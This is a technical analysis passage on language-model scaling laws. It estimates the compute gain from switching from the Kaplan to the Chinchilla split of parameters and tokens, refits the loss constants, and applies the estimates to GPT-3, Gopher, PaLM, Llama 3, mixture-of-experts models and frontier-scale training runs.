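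Parabolas are also unsuitable here because they locate the best model size but do not give the loss of a model far from it. Calculating the gain requires both, so it needs a direct fit.

Fitting the formula directly is less fragile than past attempts suggest. For any given α and β, ordinary linear regression gives the other three constants, so the search covers only two numbers instead of five. In one test case, this reduced the condition number, which measures how hard the search is, from about 3.5 × 10^11 to 11.

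### Predicting loss far from the best ratio

At 10^23 FLOPs, the Kaplan rule gives only 0.33 tokens per parameter, and few people have trained models with so little data for their size. The gain depends on the loss the formula predicts for such a model, and a small error in that loss changes the gain a lot. With the refitted constants, the predicted loss is 2.09 and the gain is 3.9. The gain would be 5.9 if the true loss were 1% higher and 2.5 if it were 1% lower.

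The Chinchilla data contain some runs in this range, but they fit badly. The five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues left out all had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. They used around 10^19 FLOPs, and some had losses up to 70% higher than other runs with similar compute, which the team could not explain.

Including the five runs in the fit gives α as 0.345, β as 0.452 and B as 12,530, but the standard error of B is 61,650, so these constants are too uncertain to replace the main refit. They would put the gain at 10^23 FLOPs at about 2.7. The gain falls because the higher β favors larger models at this budget, which makes the Kaplan rule look better.

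**Coverage of different ratios.** Many later studies fit a loss formula to runs at one or a few fixed ratios, such as 20 tokens per parameter. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) shows that many combinations of A and B fit such runs almost equally well but predict different losses at other ratios. The reason is that when D is always 20 times N, the loss from limited size and the loss from limited data are both power laws in N, with similar exponents.

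The team trained about 1,900 small models, with 5 million to 77 million parameters, and compared two designs. One used 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other combined 10 model sizes with 12 dataset sizes, so the ratio varied much more. Fits to the second design predicted held-out runs better in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons, with an average error of 0.156, compared with 0.237 for the first. On Wikipedia text, the two designs gave model-size exponents of 0.36 and 0.68, even though they used the same kind of models and the same text.

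The 1,500 comparisons are not independent, because the team repeated the fit from 30 random starts on the same training runs for each of 50 combinations of text collection, scaling law and training epoch. The second design had the lower average error in 49 of the 50 combinations. But it had no clear advantage on published collections of training runs, some of which include models above 1 billion parameters. On those collections, varied designs did better than fixed-ratio designs of the same size in only 47% to 50% of comparisons.

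Kricheli and colleagues also derived a test for whether a set of tokens-per-parameter ratios is spread widely enough to separate A from B. The Chinchilla runs, with ratios from 0.036 to 341, pass easily, but a set of runs at 20, 40, 100 and 200 fails. Constants fitted to such a narrow range may predict well near those ratios, but they are a poor basis for judging a model trained on 0.33 tokens per parameter.

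**The form of the law.** Wide coverage does not help if the formula has the wrong shape. In the Chinchilla formula, the benefit of a larger model is the same however much text it trains on. Videau and colleagues found that this is not quite true: increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the formula allows. Their alternative, the Skaling law, is:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When k = 1, the law is the same as the Chinchilla formula. The paper fitted both laws to two sets of runs, 404 from an earlier project called Farseer and 134 of its own, and held back the largest runs to test the fits. The table shows the average error in predicted loss.

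| Test | Chinchilla formula | Skaling law |
|---|---|---|
| Farseer runs, larger models | 1.48% | 0.47% |
| Farseer runs, more data | 1.98% | 0.88% |
| Farseer runs, much larger in both | 2.46% | 2.31% |
| New runs, larger models | 0.83% | 0.39% |
| New runs, more data | 1.44% | 0.58% |
| New runs, much larger in both | 5.17% | 0.70% |
| Chinchilla runs, larger models | 1.16% | 1.28% |
| Chinchilla runs, more data | 0.63% | 0.51% |

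At high budgets, the Kaplan rule gives model sizes and token counts for which the Chinchilla formula's errors are largest. An average error of 1% to 2% can change the gain at 10^23 FLOPs by half or more.

The Skaling law also works in the same calculation. Two runs have the same loss whenever the sums inside the brackets are equal, so k drops out and the formula for M still holds with the new α and β. Both exponents are larger than in the Chinchilla formula, so a bad split wastes more compute. For a model five times the best size, exponents fitted to the Farseer runs give a gain of 1.9 with the Chinchilla formula and 2.5 with the Skaling law, while those fitted to the new runs give 2.2 and 4.2.

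The Chinchilla formula may therefore underestimate the gain. The case is weaker for the Chinchilla data, where k is about 0.77 (compared with 0.31 to 0.45 in the other text datasets) and the two laws predict about equally well. The Skaling law also changes the best model size, by an amount that depends on the data. When fitted to the Farseer runs and extended to 2 × 10^25 FLOPs, it gives a best ratio of 20 to 40 tokens per parameter, while the Chinchilla formula gives about 380. On the new runs, the Skaling law's best ratio rises with compute instead of falling.

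More constants do not necessarily make a formula more accurate. *Predictable Scale* (2025) introduced the Farseer law, which has nine constants, and reports that it extrapolates much better than the Chinchilla formula. But in Videau and colleagues' tests, the Farseer law was less accurate than the Skaling law in most cases. They tried several optimizers and could not find a substantially better fit, so part of the law's error may come from the difficulty of fitting nine constants.

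Even with the right formula and data, other fits may be about as good as the best one. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) applied the standard Chinchilla fitting method to four sets of runs, including the one that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered, and then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest training budget in each set, these alternatives gave estimates of the compute needed for a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Part of the spread comes from poor optimization, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. But in a synthetic example, the estimates from two fits within 1% of the minimum still differed by a factor of 75.

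This is a fairly small problem for the gain at 10^23 FLOPs. The largest run in the Chinchilla data used about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, so the extrapolation is only about 8-fold in compute. The gain also compares two predictions from the same constants, so some of their errors cancel. The irreducible loss, for example, has no direct effect on it. The problem is more serious for budgets hundreds of times larger.

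### Which Kaplan law to use

The gain depends more on whether theLLM scaling rule is the uncorrected 2020 law (exponent 0.88) or the Kaplan rule (exponent 0.73) than on the choice of constants. The table gives the gain at 10^23 FLOPs for every combination.

| Kaplan law | Printed constants | Unrounded constants | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent 0.73, half the budget | 3.9 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Exponent 0.73, whole budget | 7.3 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
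| Exponent 0.88 | 45 | 33 | 26 |

The uncorrected law gives 0.026 tokens per parameter. This is below the lowest ratio in the Chinchilla data, so the predicted loss is little more than a guess. Kaplan and colleagues did not base their advice on this law either, so a gain of 26 or 45 is not a useful estimate of the effect of following that advice.

### Recommended inputs and range

The constants to use in the loss formula are those from Besiroglu and colleagues, with all their digits, because rounding the two exponents to 0.35 and 0.37 would lower the gain at 10^23 FLOPs from 3.9 to 3.6. The Kaplan rule to use is the one Gundlach and colleagues used, the law with exponent 0.73 applied to the whole budget.

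| Budget in FLOPs | Best estimate of the gain | Range to report |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.1 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| 10^21 | 1.4 | 1.1 to 1.9 |
| 10^22 | 2.2 | 1.4 to 3.4 |
| 10^23 | 3.9 | 2 to 7 |

The lower end of the range uses the refit, with half the budget entered in the Kaplan formula. The upper end uses the printed constants. Those constants are wrong, but at 10^23 FLOPs they give a gain only slightly above what the refit would give if the best ratio were 40 tokens per parameter, or if the true loss under the Kaplan rule were 1% higher than predicted. The range is a judgment, not a confidence interval, and the gain could exceed it if model size and data interact strongly.

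## What to compare with: the written rule or the models actually trained

The gain also depends on the starting point. This can be a developer who follows the Kaplan formula exactly, as in the calculation by Gundlach and colleagues, or a large model actually trained before the Chinchilla rule came out in 2022. Both comparisons use the same method and the same end point, which is the best split of the same compute. Only the size ratio r differs. For a real model, r is the actual parameter count divided by the best count for the model's compute.

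### GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-3 is the natural first case because Kaplan and several of his co-authors worked on it. According to Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, it has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The 6ND formula gives its training compute:

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOPs

For this budget, the Kaplan rule gives a much larger model and much less text:

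N = 1.3 × 10^9 × (3.15 × 10^23 / (8.64 × 10^19))^0.73 ≈ 518 billion parameters

D = 3.15 × 10^23 / (6 × 518 × 10^9) ≈ 101 billion tokens

With the printed constants of the Chinchilla loss formula, the best model for the budget has 24.5 billion parameters. The size ratio is therefore 518/24.5, or about 21, for the written rule and 175/24.5, or about 7.1, for GPT-3. The gains are:

Kaplan rule: (0.4516 × 21.1^−0.34 + 0.5484 × 21.1^0.28)^6.51 ≈ 11

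GPT-3: (0.4516 × 7.1^−0.34 + 0.5484 × 7.1^0.28)^6.51 ≈ 3.0

With the refitted constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the best model has 53 billion parameters. The gain falls to a factor of 5.5 over the written rule and 1.6 over GPT-3. By this estimate, a model with about 41 billion parameters, trained on about 780 billion tokens, would have matched GPT-3's loss with 1.9 × 10^23 FLOPs.

GPT-3 has about a third of the parameters that the written rule gives and 3.3 times the best number, so it is roughly halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale. It still avoids most of the waste, because the logarithm of the gain grows roughly with the square of the distance from the best size. Halving that distance therefore cuts the logarithm by about 70%.

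The lower figure is also better supported by data. GPT-3 trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter, while the written rule gives 0.2. The Chinchilla experiments had few runs at that lower ratio, and some of those fitted badly. But both gains are sensitive to small errors. A 0.5% error in the refit's predicted loss for GPT-3 could put the gain anywhere from 1.2 to 2.2, and the same error would put the gain for the written rule between 4.3 and 6.9.

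### Gopher and PaLM

The same calculation works for DeepMind's Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and for Google's PaLM. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021, since updated), a textbook, reports that PaLM has 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens.

| | GPT-3 | Gopher | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, 6ND | 3.15 × 10^23 | 5.04 × 10^23 | 2.53 × 10^24 |
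| Parameters, Kaplan rule | 518 billion | 730 billion | 2.4 trillion |
| Parameters, actual | 175 billion | 280 billion | 540 billion |
| Parameters, best split (refit) | 53 billion | 67 billion | 154 billion |
| **Gain over the Kaplan rule** | | | |
| Printed constants | 11 | 13 | 26 |
| Refit | 5.5 | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| **Gain over the actual model** | | | |
| Printed constants | 3.0 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Refit | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

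(For Gopher, the Kaplan rule gives about 800 billion parameters if the budget is 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs, the figure that Hoffmann and colleagues use.)

All these gains are calculated from the stated constants, and nobody has measured them in training runs. They reflect only how compute is split between parameters and tokens. The three models also differ in their training text, tokenizers and other details, so the formula doesn't predict the losses their developers observed.

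The written rule and the models actually trained diverge as compute grows. The gain over the written rule, calculated with the refit, nearly doubles from 5.5 at GPT-3's budget to 10.5 at PaLM's, while the gain over the actual model hardly changes. PaLM used about five times as much compute as Gopher, but its gain under the formula is slightly smaller.

The reason is that developers did not lower the ratio of tokens to parameters as the Kaplan rule requires. PaLM used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. Under the Kaplan rule, that increase means 4.6 times as many parameters and 1.8 times as many tokens. PaLM had 3.1 times as many parameters and 2.6 times as many tokens, which is close to the equal growth of the Chinchilla rule. However, GPT-3's ratio was already about ten times too low by the Chinchilla rule, and PaLM's ratio stayed close to GPT-3's.

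Applying the Kaplan rule with half the budget narrows the difference. With the refit, the gains over the rule fall to 2.9, 3.3 and 5.1, still well above the gains over the three actual models.

### How the developers chose size and data

The Kaplan paper influenced GPT-3. Brown and colleagues write that they trained much larger models on far fewer tokens than was typical, based on the paper's analysis. In their list of contributions, they credit Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with using scaling laws to help guide decisions about model size and data.

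"Typical" at the time meant models such as RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 model that learned to fill in missing words. Brown and colleagues list it at 355 million parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, or about 5,600 tokens per parameter. A 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 used about the same compute but only 113 tokens per parameter. Compared with training runs like RoBERTa-Large's, the general advice to train larger models on less text was a sensible correction.

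But the team did not apply the formula to each model. They trained eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all on 300 billion tokens, in order to study how performance depends on size. Four of them show how little the Kaplan rule explains:

| GPT-3 version | Tokens per parameter | Parameters, Kaplan rule | Parameters, best split (refit) | Gain over the actual model (refit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
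| 1.3 billion | 227 | 15 billion | 4.3 billion | 1.6 |
| 6.7 billion | 45 | 48 billion | 9.9 billion | 1.06 |
| 13 billion | 23 | 77 billion | 13.9 billion | 1.00 |
| 175 billion | 1.7 | 518 billion | 53 billion | 1.6 |

The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 came out two years before the Chinchilla paper but was almost exactly compute-optimal by that paper's standard. The 1.3-billion-parameter version wasted about the same share of its compute as the largest one, but because it was too small for its 300 billion training tokens rather than too large. OpenAI trained the smaller versions for comparison, so the largest is the best guide to what it considered a good use of compute.

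The amount of available text may have mattered too. After filtering, the GPT-3 dataset held about 500 billion tokens. The best split of GPT-3's compute budget would have required training on about 990 billion, or about two passes over the whole dataset. The team sampled the sources they considered best more often, going through Wikipedia 3.4 times but using less than half of the filtered web crawl. Saving the full factor of 1.6 would have meant collecting more text, accepting lower-quality text or repeating more of the existing text.

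DeepMind had no shortage of data. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, report that Gopher's 300 billion training tokens were only 12.8% of their dataset. The best split of Gopher's compute budget between model size and training data takes about 1.25 trillion tokens, or 53% of the dataset. They trained all six models in the Gopher family on the same number of tokens, which let them isolate the effect of scaling up the model and its compute. They describe their approach as taking an established architecture and pushing its scale. They may have chosen 300 billion tokens because GPT-3 was trained on the same number, but this is a guess.

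Rae and colleagues also plotted loss against parameters on logarithmic axes. The models from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters fell on a nearly straight line, but Gopher's loss was clearly above it on many datasets. They concluded that either Gopher was undertrained or the power law no longer held at that size. The refitted formula supports the first explanation. With 300 billion tokens, limited data adds 0.132 to the loss at any model size, while limited model size adds 0.181 at 7.1 billion parameters and only 0.050 at Gopher's 280 billion, so most of Gopher's possible further improvement required more text.

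The GPT-3 team had less warning. They plotted loss against compute instead, and found that the earlier power law held over another 100-fold increase in compute, with only small deviations.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the undertraining of large models on developers' habit of enlarging the model while keeping the data constant, at about 300 billion tokens. The Kaplan rule instead increases tokens as C^0.27. It reaches 300 billion tokens only at about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOPs, more than 50 times GPT-3's compute, so at GPT-3's scale, training on 300 billion tokens was better than following the rule. But developers could not have kept the data constant for long, because by the refit, no model trained on 300 billion tokens, however large, can match a compute-optimal run of about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOPs, which is less than PaLM used.

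The evidence about how PaLM's size was chosen is indirect. Ho and colleagues use PaLM as their example of a large pre-Chinchilla model because they think Google likely trained it before the new scaling laws were available. They rejected GPT-4 because OpenAI probably understood scaling better by then.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* traces GPT-3 directly to the 2020 advice. That fairly describes the direction developers took, but they did not follow the formula's numbers. Gundlach and colleagues are more careful about their own estimate. They say it assumes developers used Kaplan scaling and then Chinchilla scaling, but the recipe behind many models is unclear, so the result is not causal evidence.

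### The estimate by Ho and colleagues

Ho and colleagues calculated compute gains of 1.75 times at GPT-2's scale and 4 times at PaLM's by comparing the loss formulas in the Kaplan and Chinchilla papers. They add that GPT-3 was trained on about 1.7 tokens per parameter and PaLM on 1.44, "close to what the Kaplan scaling laws recommend", and infer that developers' practice was close to Kaplan scaling.

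The Kaplan rule does not support this remark. It gives 0.2 tokens per parameter for GPT-3's budget and 0.08 for PaLM's, and the actual ratios were about 9 and 19 times higher. The rule gives GPT-3's actual ratio of 1.7 only at about 2.8 × 10^21 FLOPs, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's compute. Using half the budget in the formula raises the ratios to 0.5 and 0.2, still far below the actual ones.

However, the 2020 paper contains more than one formula. Kaplan and colleagues also fitted an equation for loss as a function of model size and dataset size:

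L = [(6.4 × 10^13 / N)^0.738 + 1.8 × 10^13 / D]^0.103

Suppose a developer looks for the lowest loss this equation allows when C = 6ND. The power outside the brackets doesn't affect where the minimum lies, so the condition for the best split is:

0.738 × (6.4 × 10^13 / N)^0.738 = 1.8 × 10^13 / D

For GPT-3's compute, the solution is 171 billion parameters and 308 billion tokens, almost exactly what OpenAI used. The next table compares the ratios for all three models.

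| Tokens per parameter | GPT-3 | Gopher | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Kaplan rule | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 2020 loss equation, minimized | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Best split (refit) | 19 | 18 | 18 |

If you minimize the equation for each compute budget, the best model size grows as about C^0.58, much closer to the Chinchilla exponent than to 0.73. Ho and colleagues may have had this in mind, since their method also minimizes a loss function for each budget. The match doesn't show that OpenAI or Google chose their models this way.

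Kaplan and colleagues didn't recommend it, either. They fitted the equation to models trained until the loss on unseen text stopped improving, often with many passes over a small dataset. In that setting, D is the amount of distinct text and doesn't measure how long training takes. They instead derived the C^0.73 rule from how quickly the loss falls during training, which is what matters for a fixed compute budget.

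The equation also shows why comparing two papers' loss functions is unreliable. For PaLM's budget, the lowest loss it gives is 1.52, which is below the 1.69 that the printed Chinchilla formula treats as irreducible. If both formulas were taken literally, the 2020 approach would reach a loss that the Chinchilla approach could not match with any amount of compute. Ho and colleagues' gain of 4 must therefore come from a different loss function or some adjustment, and the short description of their method is not detailed enough to reproduce the figure.

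Their figure for PaLM's scale is still informative as a gain over the models developers actually built. It is close to the 3.6 that the printed constants give for the real PaLM, and far below the 26 for the written rule. With the refitted constants, the gain over the real PaLM is only 1.7. The starting point matters less at GPT-2's scale. For the written rule at 10^21 FLOPs, the one-formula method gives 1.85 with the printed constants and 1.45 with the refitted ones.

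### Which starting point answers which question

The written rule is the right baseline for judging the advice itself, because it shows how much compute a developer would waste by following the 2020 formula. It also gives an answer for every compute budget, so it is the right baseline for studying how the gain grows with scale. At GPT-3's compute, the best estimate of the gain is a factor of 5.5.

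A historical question, such as how much less compute OpenAI could have used to reach GPT-3's loss, has to start from the model OpenAI trained. The refit gives gains of 1.6 for GPT-3, 1.7 for PaLM and 2.0 for Gopher. A quoted gain of 1.6 to 2 for large models of that period probably comes from this comparison, and it does not conflict with a gain of 5 or 10 over the written rule.

No formula extends the historical gain to other compute budgets, because the gain depends on how developers actually trained their models. Three models are also a small sample, and they were chosen because they were among the largest of their time. An average for the whole field would require parameter and token counts for many more models, including smaller ones such as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, for which the switch would have saved nothing.

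Neither starting point shows what developers would have done after 2022 without the Chinchilla paper. They might have kept the ratio near 1.5 tokens per parameter, held the amount of data constant until progress stalled, or found the mistake some other way. DeepMind already had a reason to look for it, because Gopher had departed from the power law.

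## How to extend the estimate to today's largest training runs

The roughly tenfold saving comes from the first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, published in November 2025, and applies to a compute budget of 2 × 10^23 FLOPs. The largest known training run used about 2,500 times as much compute, and at that scale the same formula gives a saving of tens or hundreds of times. Those larger savings are hypothetical, because no developer uses Kaplan scaling for runs of that size.

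### Where the tenfold figure comes from

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know how large the gain was in a given year, so they needed a typical compute budget for each year. They took it from the trend among notable AI models, whose training compute grows by a factor of about 4.1 per year. For 2025 the trend gives 2 × 10^23 FLOPs. At that budget, the Kaplan rule gives a model with 372 billion parameters, while the best split under the printed Chinchilla constants gives 20 billion. The size ratio is 18.6, so the gain is:

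(0.4516 × 18.6^−0.34 + 0.5484 × 18.6^0.28)^6.51 ≈ 9.4

This is the "nearly 10×" reported in the first version. The current version ends its analysis in 2023, though it cites work from as late as September 2026. For 2023, the trend gives 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, and the reported gain is 3.7×. Both versions use the same formula, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of year.

Forethought summarized the result in August 2026 as a "~10x or more gain at frontier scales", without giving a compute budget. It probably used the first version of the paper, because its summary gives a gain of about 91x for the change from LSTMs to transformers at 2017 compute levels, while the current version gives 77x.

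The extended estimate also depends on which constants are used. With the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the gain is 2.4 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, 4.8 at 2 × 10^23, and 10 at about 2 × 10^24, which is slightly less compute than Google used for PaLM. With the printed constants, the gain reaches 10 at about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOPs.

### What "frontier" means

Gundlach and colleagues call their trend the "compute frontier" but distinguish it from the steeper line through the best model at each date. Their 2025 point is below the 3.15 × 10^23 FLOPs that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The trend therefore describes an ordinary notable model, though most readers would take "frontier" to mean the largest runs.

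Epoch AI lists the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10^26 FLOPs to train.

Notable and frontier models differ mostly in their level of training compute, since the growth rates are similar. Epoch AI found recent growth of four- to fivefold per year for notable models, frontier models and the top language models when it analyzed each group separately. In its November 2026 figures, Epoch AI (2026) puts growth for frontier language models at fivefold per year since 2020. At 4.1-fold growth per year, the trend for notable models would take about five and a half years to rise from its 2025 level to Grok 4's training compute.

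Estimates for individual models are rough because most leading developers keep their training compute secret. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOPs to train, but it labels the figure speculative and considers anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 plausible.

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling paper, said that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOPs to train, and some much less. He added that outsiders generally overestimate the company's training compute, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The 10^26 limit applies to most of the models, so the largest may have used more.

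The Claude figure also includes training that the gain does not apply to. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum thread, notes that the figure covers post-training, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its answers. The Chinchilla formula predicts only the loss from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. If half of a 10^26 budget went to post-training, pretraining would have only 5 × 10^25 FLOPs, and the calculation should use that figure throughout. With the refit, that lowers the gain over the Kaplan rule from 39 to 30.

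### What the formula gives above 10^23 FLOPs

The next table extends the calculation to the largest runs. The first column is the training compute of a developer who follows the Kaplan rule. The last column uses the half-budget reading of the rule, in which the developer enters half of that compute in the formula for model size but still spends all of it on training. At 10^26 FLOPs, this reading gives a model with 21 trillion parameters instead of 35 trillion. The smaller model is trained on more text, so less compute is wasted.

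| Compute spent, in FLOPs | Parameters, Kaplan rule | Parameters, best split (refit) | Gain, printed constants | Gain, refit | Gain, refit, with half the budget in the size formula only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^23 | 372 billion | 42 billion | 9.4 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| 10^24 | 1.2 trillion | 96 billion | 18 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| 10^25 | 6.5 trillion | 312 billion | 46 | 17 | 7.7 |
| 10^26 | 35 trillion | 1.0 trillion | 130 | 39 | 17 |
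| 5 × 10^26 | 112 trillion | 2.3 trillion | 270 | 73 | 30 |

"Tenfold or more" is therefore correct for the largest runs, but imprecise. For a run that uses 10^26 FLOPs, the estimated gain ranges from 17-fold, with the smaller Kaplan model and the refit, to 130-fold, with the larger Kaplan model and the printed constants.

At that budget, the Kaplan rule also gives a model that nobody would build, with 35 trillion parameters and only 480 billion training tokens. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on almost three times as much text with less than a hundredth of the compute. Kaplan and colleagues also expected their rule to fail well before budgets reached this size.

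The loss formula is extrapolated just as far beyond its data. The largest run in the Chinchilla dataset used about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, and 10^26 is more than 7,000 times that. The refit predicts a loss of 1.938 for the Kaplan model, of which 0.009 comes from limited model size and 0.111 from limited data. The gain would be about 90 instead of 39 if the true loss were 1% higher, and about 15 if it were 1% lower.

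The gain also depends on which developer spends the 10^26 FLOPs. In the table, it is the one following the Kaplan rule, and the other developer reaches the same loss with 10^26/39, or about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOPs. If the compute-optimal developer spends 10^26 FLOPs instead, the refit implies that a developer following the Kaplan rule would need about 4.6 × 10^28 FLOPs to reach the same loss, which is a gain of 460. The Kaplan model would have 3 quadrillion parameters. The two conventions give similar results near 10^20 FLOPs, where the gain is small, but at 10^26 FLOPs they differ by more than a factor of ten.

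A more realistic comparison starts from what developers did before 2022. GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM all had between 1 and 2 tokens per parameter. Suppose a developer kept to 1.5 tokens per parameter with a budget of 10^26 FLOPs:

N = √(10^26 / (6 × 1.5)) ≈ 3.3 trillion parameters

D = 1.5 × N ≈ 5 trillion tokens

According to the refit, this model is 3.3 times the best size, and correcting that saves only a factor of 1.6 in compute, about the same as for GPT-3. So the gain over the old practice hardly grows with scale, provided that the old practice was to keep a constant ratio. With the printed constants, the gain is a factor of 4.4.

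### Training small models for longer

Many developers today overtrain, meaning they train a smaller model on more data than would give the lowest loss for the same training compute. The Kaplan rule departs from the optimum in the opposite direction, with a larger model trained on less data.

Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, is a good example. It has 8 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 1,900 per parameter. Its training compute was:

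6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOPs

With the refitted constants, the two parts of the loss are:

482.01 / (8 × 10^9)^0.3478 ≈ 0.173

2,085.43 / (1.5 × 10^13)^0.3658 ≈ 0.032

Nearly all of the reducible loss now comes from the model's small size. The best model for this budget has 81 billion parameters, so the size ratio is about 0.099 and the gain is:

(0.5126 × 0.099^−0.3478 + 0.4874 × 0.099^0.3658)^5.61 ≈ 5.5

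A compute-optimal run would therefore reach the same loss with about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOPs. The model would have 34 billion parameters and train on about 640 billion tokens.

The smaller model saves compute overall if people use it enough. Processing one token takes about two FLOPs per parameter, which is 1.6 × 10^10 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 6.8 × 10^10 for the 34-billion-parameter model. Meta used an extra 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs to train the smaller model, which saves about 5.2 × 10^10 FLOPs on every token in use. The two models' total compute is equal after about 11 trillion tokens of use, fewer than Llama 3 8B processed in training. This estimate ignores memory, which also favors the smaller model.

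Llama 3 8B gives up most of the gain from Chinchilla scaling. At its training compute of 7.2 × 10^23 FLOPs, the Kaplan rule gives 947 billion parameters and 127 billion tokens, and the refit estimates that switching to the best split gains a factor of 7.0. Llama 3 8B gives up a factor of 5.5, which leaves about 1.3. The formula therefore predicts almost the same loss for both models, 2.03 for the Kaplan model and 2.02 for Llama 3 8B. But the Kaplan model would take more than 100 times as much compute to run.

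The factor of 5.5 is an extrapolation. The highest ratio in the Chinchilla data is 341 tokens per parameter, less than a fifth of Llama 3 8B's, and Llama 3 8B's training compute is about 55 times that of the largest run in the recovered data. No run in the original experiments used more than 500 billion tokens. The factor is 2.0 with the printed constants, and a 1% error in the loss predicted by the refit would put it anywhere from 3.1 to 9.3.

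Overtraining is also a choice developers make for each model. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on a similar amount of text, about 15.6 trillion tokens. That is 39 tokens per parameter, and by the refit the run took only about 7% more compute than an optimal one.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Most of the large open models of 2025 and 2026 are mixture-of-experts models. A layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 such experts and uses 8 of them for each token, plus one that it always uses, according to the forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*.

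The next table uses the developers' published parameter and token counts and includes Llama 3 for comparison. Training compute is 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters (those used for each token).

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
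| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 480 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (2025) | 22 billion | 235 billion | 36 trillion | 1,600 | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| GLM-5 (2026) | 40 billion | 744 billion | 28.5 trillion | 710 | 6.8 × 10^24 |

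All the newer models have hundreds of tokens per active parameter or more. The Chinchilla formula doesn't give a reliable estimate of the compute wasted at these ratios, because it has only one parameter count, N, and was fitted to dense models. For DeepSeek-V3's training compute, the refit gives an optimal dense model of about 177 billion parameters. Compared with that, DeepSeek-V3 is about five times too small by its active parameters and nearly four times too large by its total parameters. Neither comparison is right, because the inactive experts increase what the model can store without adding much compute per token.

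The calculation needs a scaling law for mixture-of-experts models, and the published ones disagree about how much compute these models save. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant gain of 2 over dense transformers. Forethought argues that the gain is probably larger and grows with compute, citing two papers. *Towards Greater Leverage* estimates a gain of 7 at 10^22 FLOPs, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts* estimates 20 at 10^20. These two estimates also disagree, since the higher gain is at the smaller budget. Until the difference is settled, a gain over the Kaplan rule calculated for dense models should not be applied to mixture-of-experts models without adjustment.

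The best number of tokens per active parameter is uncertain as well. In the thread started by backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov had guessed 120 for a model that uses an eighth of its parameters, and lowered this to 60 after Anthropic's statement. Both are well above the 20 of the Chinchilla rule. Nesov also lowered a guess for the active parameters of the Claude Opus 4 series from 650 billion to 450 billion. Together the two changes reduce the calculated pretraining compute by about three quarters:

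6 × (6.5 × 10^11)² × 120 ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOPs

6 × (4.5 × 10^11)² × 60 ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOPs

Anthropic has not published either number for any Claude model, so these figures mainly show how little outsiders know about the split in the largest commercial models.

The split can also change as a model is trained further. Nesov suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic keep training existing models on more text and release several versions along the way. If so, an early version might be compute-optimal while a later one with the same number of parameters is overtrained, and a single size ratio would not describe the whole series.

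### Limited text

Large runs need far more text under the Chinchilla rule than under the Kaplan rule, so a shortage of text could prevent developers from getting the full benefit of the switch.

Whether there is enough training text depends on which constants are used. For 10^26 FLOPs, the best split takes 16 trillion tokens with the refit constants and 50 trillion with the printed ones. For a run the size of Grok 4, it takes 36 trillion with the refit constants and 122 trillion with the printed ones. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, so both refit amounts are feasible, but 122 trillion is not, at least without repeating text.

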